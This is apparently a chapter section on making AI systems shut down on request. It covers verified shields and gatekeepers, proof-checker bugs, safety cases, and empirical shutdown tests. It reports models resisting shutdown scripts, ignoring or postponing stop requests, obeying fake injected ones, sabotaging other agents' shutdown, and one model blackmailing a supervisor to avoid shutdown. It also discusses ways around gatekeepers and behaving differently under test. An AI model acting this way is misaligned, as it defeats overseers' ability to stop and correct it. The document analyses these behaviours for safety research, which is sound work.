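Developers can leave the learned agent unverified, route everything it does through a small gatekeeper, and prove that whatever passes the gatekeeper is safe. Wiring the stop button to the power supply uses the same idea, since the button works whatever the robot's network computes. Carey's small verified module, which could override the rest of the system, was a version of this approach. The proof doesn't use the network's weights, so the network's size doesn't matter.

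### A shield for a water tank

In reinforcement learning, a gatekeeper of this kind is called a shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) shows how to compute one from a safety specification and a rough model of how the environment can behave.

In one of their examples, an agent learns to run a hot water tank using little energy by opening and closing an inlet valve. The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and the outflow is always 0 to 1 litres per second. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The agent has to learn how energy use depends on the water level, but the shield doesn't need that information.

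The shield treats the problem as a game against an environment that always picks the worst flow within those limits. Suppose the agent tries to open the valve at 94 litres. Over the next three seconds, 6 litres could flow in and none out, which would fill the tank, so the shield forbids it. At 93 litres the level could reach only 99, so the shield allows it. By the same reasoning, it forbids closing the valve below 4 litres. A check that covered only the next second would let the agent open the valve at 97 litres, and the tank could then fill before the agent was able to close the valve.

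The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions, or it can wait for the agent to choose and replace an unsafe choice. If the shield replaces unsafe choices, the agent may never learn to avoid them, so the shield has to stay on after training. In the experiments, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones and often learned faster. A simulated car with a shield never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training.

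Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded agent can violate the specification only after the environment does something the model excludes. The shield has no strategy for that case. If a worn valve lets in 3 litres per second, opening it when the tank holds 93 litres can add 9 litres and flood the room.

The shield also needs reliable information. In an experiment with the video game Seaquest, the agent steered a submarine using only the images on the screen, but the shield got the depth, the oxygen level and the number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. A warehouse has no simulator to supply the positions of the pallets, and if a network has to infer them from camera images, the shield's guarantee depends on that unverified network.

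*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes much of the labour by generating the model from a gridworld, so the user doesn't have to write or even read the model. This is possible because a gridworld is already a program with complete rules.

### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, extend the idea to AI systems in general. They ask for a world model that predicts the effects of the system's outputs, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows how far the system meets the specification within the model. The AI system itself can remain a black box. They rank the possible versions of each part by how much safety it would provide:

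| Part | Near the bottom of the scale | In the middle | At the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Causal models that experts have fully audited | No model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Safety specification | Human judges' intuitions | Hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | Everything people might want, in every context |
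| Verifier | Improvised tests | Automated attacks that use the system's internal states | A sound bound on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough to read |

A rule that a stop signal cuts the power belongs in the middle column. Corrigibility would need a specification much closer to the top. Dalrymple and colleagues cite the 2015 corrigibility paper, safe interruptibility and the off-switch game as sources of conditions that make a system safer without ensuring its safety.

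They also recommend monitoring the system while it runs and disabling it if the world model turns out to be wrong. That would have helped with the worn valve, provided the monitor detected the extra water before the tank was full.

### Is any world model accurate enough?

Dickson's forum post *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to rule out internal bugs in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. In one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

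The post is most persuasive about biology. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading team simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, chosen for its simplicity. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes a similar objection, comparing the demand to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

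A commenter on Dickson's post replies that Dalrymple and colleagues had narrower guarantees in mind, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens, or AI hardware with a remote kill switch. Some of their examples are that narrow, but Dickson's objection seems right about another, an AI system that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a set bound.

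Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered the general complaint that the world is too complex to model. They would include the model's own uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a policy that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Small risks add up here as they do over repeated short checks. A 99% guarantee for a whole day at one step per second would require ε to be below one in 8.6 million, and that bound would have to hold for the plans the agent actually proposes. An agent that searches through many plans may favour those that the model gets wrong, just as the robot with a learned reward favoured the plan with a flawed score.

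They also argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if it can, accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because an attacker needs to predict only one course of events and can choose one that is easy to predict, while a guarantee has to cover every possible course of events.

Their remaining reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to build the model, but it doesn't make the model accurate. The two sides may disagree less than it seems, because Dickson allows for guarantees about rough approximations over short periods, and the formula offers something similar.

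### Safeguarded AI changes course

ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has funded work on these ideas since mid-2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led at first. The original plan was to have frontier AI do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through verified gatekeepers.

The programme dropped its machine-learning strand in late 2025 because it expected many of the necessary AI capabilities to arrive soon without its help (ARIA, 2025). The programme's new thesis, which Ammann published in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026, redirects the £18 million set aside for that strand to tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann, who now directs the programme, considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme has therefore turned to making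 society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

The thesis sets goals up to the end of 2027 and doesn't yet report a verified gatekeeper for an AI system. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes eight new projects, sharing £22 million, that will test whether AI can help prove the security of production software and hardware. One aim is to contain AI agents.

The programme's new direction may not set back work on shutdown much, because a stop signal travels through ordinary software and hardware, which the programme now aims to verify.

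### What a gatekeeper can guarantee about stopping

Stopping is one of the easier properties for a gatekeeper to enforce. In the notation that Alshiekh and colleagues use, the specification could be

G(pressed → X off)

where G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". An engineer could prove this for a relay and a few lines of code, assuming that the hardware works. For a language-model agent in a data centre, "off" could mean that the gatekeeper ends its processes, revokes its passwords and closes its network connections. The gatekeeper can't do this to a copy on someone else's computer, so it also has to control what leaves the data centre. For a car on a motorway, "off" has to mean that a trustworthy backup system brings the car to a safe stop, and then the backup needs a proof as well.

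None of this prevents the agent from influencing the people who send the signal. A robot that talks the staff out of ever pressing the button satisfies the formula, because "pressed" is never true.

Requiring the staff to make the same decisions whatever the robot does would rule out manipulation, but it would also stop them from acting on honest reports. Proofs of similar requirements exist for software. seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, has proofs that information doesn't leak between programs that are supposed to be separate, but those proofs rely on closing the channel between the programs. People who supervise a robot have to see what it is doing, and if it reports a fault, they should become more likely to press the button. The designer therefore needs a rule that permits honest reports and forbids manipulation, and a model of how people respond to each, but neither exists.

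Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of people that is both accurate and easy to interpret. They suggest proving that the specification holds for every behaviour in a set of possible human behaviours. This is a sensible way to handle ignorance about how people will act, but if the set includes staff who never press the shutdown button, the proof can't rely on a press to prevent any harm. The gatekeeper then has to keep the robot safe without their help, and the button adds nothing to the guarantee.

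Keeping the button within reach is an intermediate case. An engineer could shine a light beam across the floor in front of the button and have the power cut automatically whenever something interrupts the beam. A proof can then use an unbroken beam in place of the missing definition of a reachable button. But the beam is only a proxy, and the robot could make the button unreachable without interrupting it by stacking pallets against the door to the room.

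A time limit reduces what the robot can gain from such tricks. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a fixed period, after which it shuts down unless it passes verification again. With an eight-hour limit and a timer that the robot can't reach, the robot can gain at most eight hours by blocking the button. It could still try to influence whoever approves it for another eight hours.

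### Bugs at the edges of verified software

A gatekeeper is software, and researchers have found bugs in software that comes with proofs. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that coordinate work across several computers. The researchers found the bugs through code review and testing, and some of them could crash servers.

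The location of the bugs is more informative than their number. Faria (2017), in a mailing-list post about the study, quotes its finding that all of them were where verified parts met something else, either in the specifications, the auxiliary tools, or the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects the verified part to the rest of the computer. The researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the verified protocols and found none, which is strong evidence that proofs work for what they cover.

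MIT's lecture notes on the *Study of correctness of verified systems* explain that a specification can be too weak, for instance if it leaves open whether a system may carry out the same request twice. A gatekeeper's specification could have a similar gap. A gatekeeper could satisfy "Every stop order that arrives cuts the power" even if the network lost a stop order on its way.

seL4 publishes a list of what its proofs assume. The compiler is no longer a concern, since the proofs now extend to the binary code that the machine runs. Five items remain:

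- Assembly code: the short passages written directly in the processor's own instructions are correct.
- Boot code: the code that starts the kernel is correct.
- Machine interface: the kernel's low-level functions for controlling the hardware, such as those that manage its fast temporary memory, behave as the model describes.
- Hardware: the machine works as the model predicts. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* adds that nobody has tampered with it and that it runs within its operating conditions.
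- Direct memory access (DMA): devices that can write to memory without going through the processor don't overwrite anything they shouldn't.

These assumptions are reasonable for most purposes but less safe when something capable is looking for a way around them. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents acted outside a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. By August, the company was tightening its sandboxing, network access and permissions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

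### A false proof that passed two checkers

People can rely on a long proof only if the program that checks it is correct. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people don't have to understand a proof if they can trust its checker, which may need only a few hundred lines of code. Widely used proof assistants have more complicated checkers. In Lean, people and AI systems write proofs, and a core program called the kernel checks every step.

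On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof because of a bug in its kernel. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof three days later to a short proof of "False", a statement that can never be true and from which every other statement follows. The developers released a fix within an hour of his report.

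A second, independent checker called Nanoda also accepted the disproof, according to *Why is it all in the kernel?* on the blog Machine Logic. Nanoda didn't have the same bug, but Kumar's proof also exploited a different bug in Nanoda, according to the release notes from Lean (2026). Machine Logic adds that people have found such errors in many other proof assistants, including Isabelle.

Less than a week before the fix, Lean (2026) had fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. This bug was less serious because an attacker could exploit it only from inside the same running program, where easier ways to cheat already existed.

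Someone writing an honest proof is unlikely to hit either bug by accident. The risk is greater when a gatekeeper accepts proofs from the agent it guards, because training could reward the agent for anything the checker accepts. AI helped find both bugs, so a capable agent might find the next one before the developers do. Using several checkers, or a simpler logic with a smaller checker, makes it harder for the agent to get a false proof accepted.

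### Assurance by argument

Proofs rely heavily on assumptions, so someone has to argue that the assumptions hold. Engineers in safety-critical industries do this with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI called for safety cases in September 2026.

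A safety case for the warehouse robot might claim that the staff can always stop it within a second. The proof about the relay would support one step of the argument. Test records would support the claim that the relay's hardware works, and unannounced drills could show whether the staff notice trouble and press the button. Unlike a proof, a safety case can include evidence about people. However, no program can check whether the evidence is good enough, and a reviewer may accept a persuasive case that is wrong.

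### The five claims for a gatekeeper

The gatekeeper handles change better than the other designs so far (claim 5). Developers can retrain or replace the network without changing the proof, but they do have to keep track of what the agent can do. Suppose the warehouse gives the robot an account for ordering supplies. The gatekeeper still stops the robot from pushing a pallet in front of the button, but the robot could have a delivery driver leave one there.

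The theorem covers a program that people wrote and can read, so the gap between the theorem and the deployed system (claim 4) is much smaller than it would be for a trained network. The guarantee fails if the agent can affect the world without going through the gatekeeper. There is good reason to trust the mathematics (claim 3). The water tank example shows that a system can meet all the conditions and still do useful work, and errors in proof checkers are rare enough to matter mainly when the agent supplies the proofs.

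The world model (claim 2) can be accurate for a relay and a power line. It becomes less reliable as the gatekeeper has to judge more of the agent's effects, and there is hardly any model of how the agent affects people's decisions. This also limits the specification (claim 1). A gatekeeper can guarantee that the system stops when the signal arrives, but corrigibility also requires that the system leave people free to decide whether to send it.

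## Language models told to shut down

Whether a language model lets people shut it down depends on its behaviour. Most theorems about ideal agents assume an agent that maximises a known reward, so they don't cover language models.

Some of their other assumptions do fit. With fixed weights, a language model is a policy that turns the text so far into a probability for each possible next token. A Markov decision process can describe it if the state includes all of that text and any notes the system keeps. Carey and Everitt's definition of shutdown instructability also applies, but it requires obedience with probability 1, and a language model usually gives every possible output some probability, including a refusal to stop. At most, one could establish that such a model rarely refuses. The network is too large for anyone to calculate the refusal rate exactly, so developers have to estimate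 it from tests.

### A maths test with a shutdown script

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models maths problems, which the models fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would run a shutdown script. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

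Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When the user's prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, the resistance rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the prompt added that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the current task. It fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

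Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, ran a similar test at Google DeepMind. They counted a model as compliant only if it ran the command immediately after the warning, so even trying to hand in its answers early counted as a failure. Each row of the table covers 1,000 runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| What the model learned about shutdown | Complied at once |
|---|---|
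| Nothing until the warning | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over the problems, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but shutdown comes only after it has handed in its answers | 100% |

The last three set-ups also produced full compliance from o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each. In 89% of the failures in the second row, Gemini's written reasoning discussed whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that unclear instructions explain the resistance better than a drive to survive. They don't claim that their wording would work elsewhere, and they didn't test Grok 4, the model for which clearer instructions had worked least well.

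A commenter on their post replied that the models were still reasoning as theory predicts for almost any goal, since shutdown would have kept them from finishing their task. On this view, an explicit instruction overrides that reasoning only for the behaviour it names. One of the investigators answered that the problem becomes much more manageable if a line in the prompt can reliably make models put obedience first. The data fit both readings, and under either one, a result obtained with one wording is weak evidence about what would happen with another.

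### Signed requests in the middle of a task

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested newer models in more varied settings. They took a recorded work session, cut it off at a random point, inserted a request to stop and recorded how the model responded. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first ask to have the request's digital signature checked, which shows whether the request comes from the authorised operator. A model that obeyed every request to stop without this check would let any attacker halt it.

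The sessions came from SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real developers' conversations with coding agents). Combining seven models, 50 sessions from each source, six wordings and ten cut-off points gave 63,000 tests. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

In smaller experiments, Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check, or hid a fake stop request in a file or query result that the model was reading.

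| Model | SWE-bench, with check: failed to comply | Terminal-Bench, with check: failed to comply | Terminal-Bench, no check: failed to comply | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
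| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a check to verify who is asking, models tend to either obey fake shutdown requests or ignore genuine ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually obeyed genuine requests but also obeyed most fake ones, while Fable 5 ignored nearly all the fake requests and almost a quarter of the genuine ones. With the check, Fable 5 obeyed every genuine request on Terminal-Bench, which is good evidence for giving models one.

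On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the failures to stop came after the check had confirmed the signature, so verification doesn't always lead a model to comply. Some models gave unfinished work as their reason. Kimi K3 treated a warning about its token budget, which included an order to stop, as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". The SWE-chat failure rate overstates resistance somewhat, because in 18.5% of the failures the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone. In most failures on the two benchmarks, the model issued its next command without explicitly refusing to stop, so a monitor that looked only for refusals would miss them.

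### Preventing the request, and protecting other agents

Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that a model would get a perfect score on ShutdownMod if it manipulated its operator into never requesting shutdown. Thorstad describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The scenario was contrived and the model is now old, but the experiment left room for a model to manipulate people to avoid shutdown, which ShutdownMod does not test.

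A model might also interfere with another agent's shutdown. Amelie Knecht, Ulysse Schaller and colleagues tested 17 models for this in September 2026. According to the Financial Express, they found sabotage in 38.3% of runs with several agents, compared with 8.4% of control runs. The rate rose when the shutdown was harder to reverse and when more agents took part. An explicit instruction not to interfere lowered the rate but didn't eliminate it.

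Most of the formal designs don't address whether an agent would interfere with another agent's shutdown. The five requirements of 2015 cover an agent's own shutdown button and the agents it builds, but not the buttons of other agents it works with. A neutral agent has no preference about how long it runs, but a neutral parcel-sorting agent could still block another robot's button if that robot's help led to more sorted parcels at every run length. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (2026) shows that agents that are corrigible individually can become incorrigible as a group once they respond to one another strategically, so proving that each agent is corrigible separately does not prove that the group is.

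### What 300 clean runs allow

Suppose a model complies in all of 300 independent test runs. If its true failure rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when p is about 0.99%, so testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit is 3 divided by the number of clean runs. At a failure rate of 1%, a million uses would produce about 10,000 failures.

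| Clean runs | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | about 10,000 |
| 500 (o3 with clear instructions) | 0.6% | about 6,000 |
| 1,000 (Gemini 2.5 Pro with clear instructions) | 0.3% | about 3,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | about 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rates may be far lower. But testers would need about 58 million runs with no failures to show with 95% confidence that a million uses have at least a 95% chance of producing none.

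Grok 4.6 gave 300 clean results on SWE-bench without the signature check, and Biyani and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 0%. They compute the interval by resampling the observed results, which can only produce zeros when every result is zero. The calculation above allows a rate of up to 1%, and even that is optimistic because the 300 responses came from only 50 tasks. If responses to the same task always had the same result, the 300 responses would count as 50 independent tests, and the limit would be 5.8%.

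### Tests that differ from use

The calculation assumes that every test and every later use is an independent draw from the same pool of situations. This assumption fails when conditions change. With the same six wordings, and again without the signature check, Grok 4.6 failed 7.3% of Terminal-Bench tests, so the 1% limit was valid only for tasks like those in SWE-bench. Fable 5's failure rate on Terminal-Bench rose from zero in 3,000 tests to 23% when the signature check was removed.

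Test awareness is harder to correct for, because the outcome then depends on whether the model thinks it is being tested. A model that recognised every test and complied each time would pass any number of them. Suppose instead that a model recognises 95% of tests and always complies in those, but resists 20% of the time when it thinks a shutdown request is real. It fails only 1% of tests, so it has about a 5% chance of passing 300 in a row. If it recognises every real request as real, it will resist about 200,000 of every million.

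Biyani and colleagues asked two other AI models to judge how likely each transcript was to be a test. The average score was 0.948 for SWE-bench and 0.975 for Terminal-Bench, but 0.788 for SWE-chat, close to the 0.807 for transcripts of real use. Replaying real conversations seems to make the tests look more like real use. However, the SWE-chat sessions had scored only 0.430 before the shutdown exchange, so the exchange made them look much more like tests. The scores also depend on the judges' ability to recognise tests, and the tested models may be better at it.

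Failures are also correlated across uses. Thousands of copies of a model run on the same weights, so a new system prompt or an attacker's message can make many of them fail at once. Even if the average failure rate is low, most copies could ignore the stop signal on the same day.

### When good behaviour carries over

Developers could rely more on tests if they could prove that good behaviour survives small changes in the environment. Evan Ryan Gunter, Yevgeny Liokumovich and Victoria Krakovna prove two results of this kind in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*. They call an environment safe if the agent ends up in a shutdown state it can't leave.

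The first result covers agents that come close to maximising a known reward. Two states count as near if every action brings a similar reward in both and leads to similar next states:

d(s, s′) = max over actions a of [c_R · |R(s, a) − R(s′, a)| + c_T · W(s, s′, a)]

Here W measures how much probability must move between states, and how far, to turn one set of next-state probabilities into the other. The constants c_R and c_T add up to 1 and weight present rewards against later behaviour. Two environments are near if every state in each has a near counterpart in the other.

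If every policy within ε of optimal in an environment shuts down within N steps on average, then in any sufficiently near environment, every policy within ε/2 of optimal shuts down within N + 1 steps on average. The theorem also requires that no other state closely resemble shutdown.

That condition excludes what Gunter and colleagues call "playing dead". Suppose a change in the warehouse replaces the robot's stopped state with a standby state, from which it has a one-in-a-million chance of restarting at each step. The new environment is very near the old one by this measure, but the robot never shuts down permanently.

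Their notion of safety is weak, because an agent can resist for a long time and still count as safe if it stops eventually. Adding a one-in-10,000 chance of permanent breakdown to every step would make any environment safe in this sense.

The second result fits language models better because it covers a fixed policy and requires no reward function. Each state includes an embedding, the list of numbers by which the network represents its input. Environments are near if their states have similar embeddings and each action leads to similar next states with similar probabilities. As the distance grows from zero, the probability of eventually shutting down falls by at most B per unit of distance, where

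B = 1/(1 − λ) · [1 + 1/(1 − λ)] · (number of shutdown states)

The number λ is close to 1 when shutdown takes a long time. A λ of 0.999 corresponds to runs of about 1,000 steps. With one shutdown state, B is then about a million, and the total distance has to stay below 10⁻⁸ to keep the loss of safety below one percentage point.

That distance is the sum of the shifts of all the embeddings, multiplied by half the number of states and by a limit on how sharply the network's output responds to a shift. With a million states and a limit of 1, if all the embeddings shifted equally, each could shift by at most about 2 × 10⁻²⁰. By comparison, the certificates for GPT-2 covered shifts of up to 0.002. The theorem also holds only for sufficiently small changes, and it gives no threshold for how small they must be.

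Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the permitted changes may be too small to be practical. They add that a more capable model will distinguish tests from real use more clearly, which moves the embeddings further apart. Developers can still measure that distance to tell when a test no longer resembles real use.

### What training leaves open

An earlier theorem by Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) concerns states that an agent never visited during training. As Thorstad restates it, the agent learns some reward function that leads to the best possible behaviour in every state it did visit. Many reward functions do this, and they can assign any values to the unvisited states. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent is equally likely to learn any of them.

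The agent then enters a new state, where it can shut down or move on to other unvisited states. Some of these are recurrent, meaning the agent can keep returning to them. If shutting down is best under a given reward function, it stops being best when the rewards of the shutdown state and a recurrent state are swapped, provided the discount factor is close enough to 1. The agent can then keep collecting the higher reward by returning to the recurrent state.

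The swapped function fits the training data just as well, so it is equally likely. Every reward function that favours shutdown therefore has a counterpart that doesn't, and the probability of shutdown is at most one half. This probability falls further as the number of recurrent states increases. In the simplest case, the warehouse robot can shut down or go to one of nine new places and stay there forever. Shutting down is best only if the shutdown state has the highest reward of the ten, which has a probability of one in ten.

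Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. He imagines someone who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time. The person could steal it, kill it or frighten children with it, but these extra options hardly make walking away less likely, because the person already knows that stealing is wrong. Trained networks also learn general features of situations, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. A model could likewise learn to honour shutdown requests and do so in new settings.

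The ShutdownMod results support him to some extent. If these requests had been new to the models and all rewards had been equally likely, the models should have stopped at most half the time, but they complied in more than 96% of tests on each of the three sources. But nobody outside the companies knows how many shutdown requests the models were trained on, so the requests may not have been new.

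The theorem still shows that perfect behaviour in training doesn't logically determine behaviour elsewhere. How far good behaviour carries over is an empirical question, and the 23% for Fable 5 without a signature check suggests that it depends on details. Thorstad accepts that it may be wise to include many shutdown requests in training. Like Thornley's theorem about preferences, this theorem assumes an agent that acts consistently on what it values.

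### California's order

On 18 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on the oversight of frontier AI. According to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026), the order gives officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to state law, but doesn't yet require companies to install a kill switch. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully.

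Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports a proposal for a kill switch whose effectiveness an independent organisation would verify on an ongoing basis. The organisation could ask for a proof about the software and hardware that carry the shutdown signal, but for the model's own behaviour it would have to rely on tests and repeat them with each new version. It could also hold drills, but a year of weekly drills without a failure would only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 5.6%.

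Someone also needs the authority to use the switch. The Financial Express reports that about 80% of the 1,213 AI incidents Oren Perez analysed in *The Law of Stop* (September 2026) had no usable way to stop the system. In four out of five of those cases, the missing element was legal, not technical.
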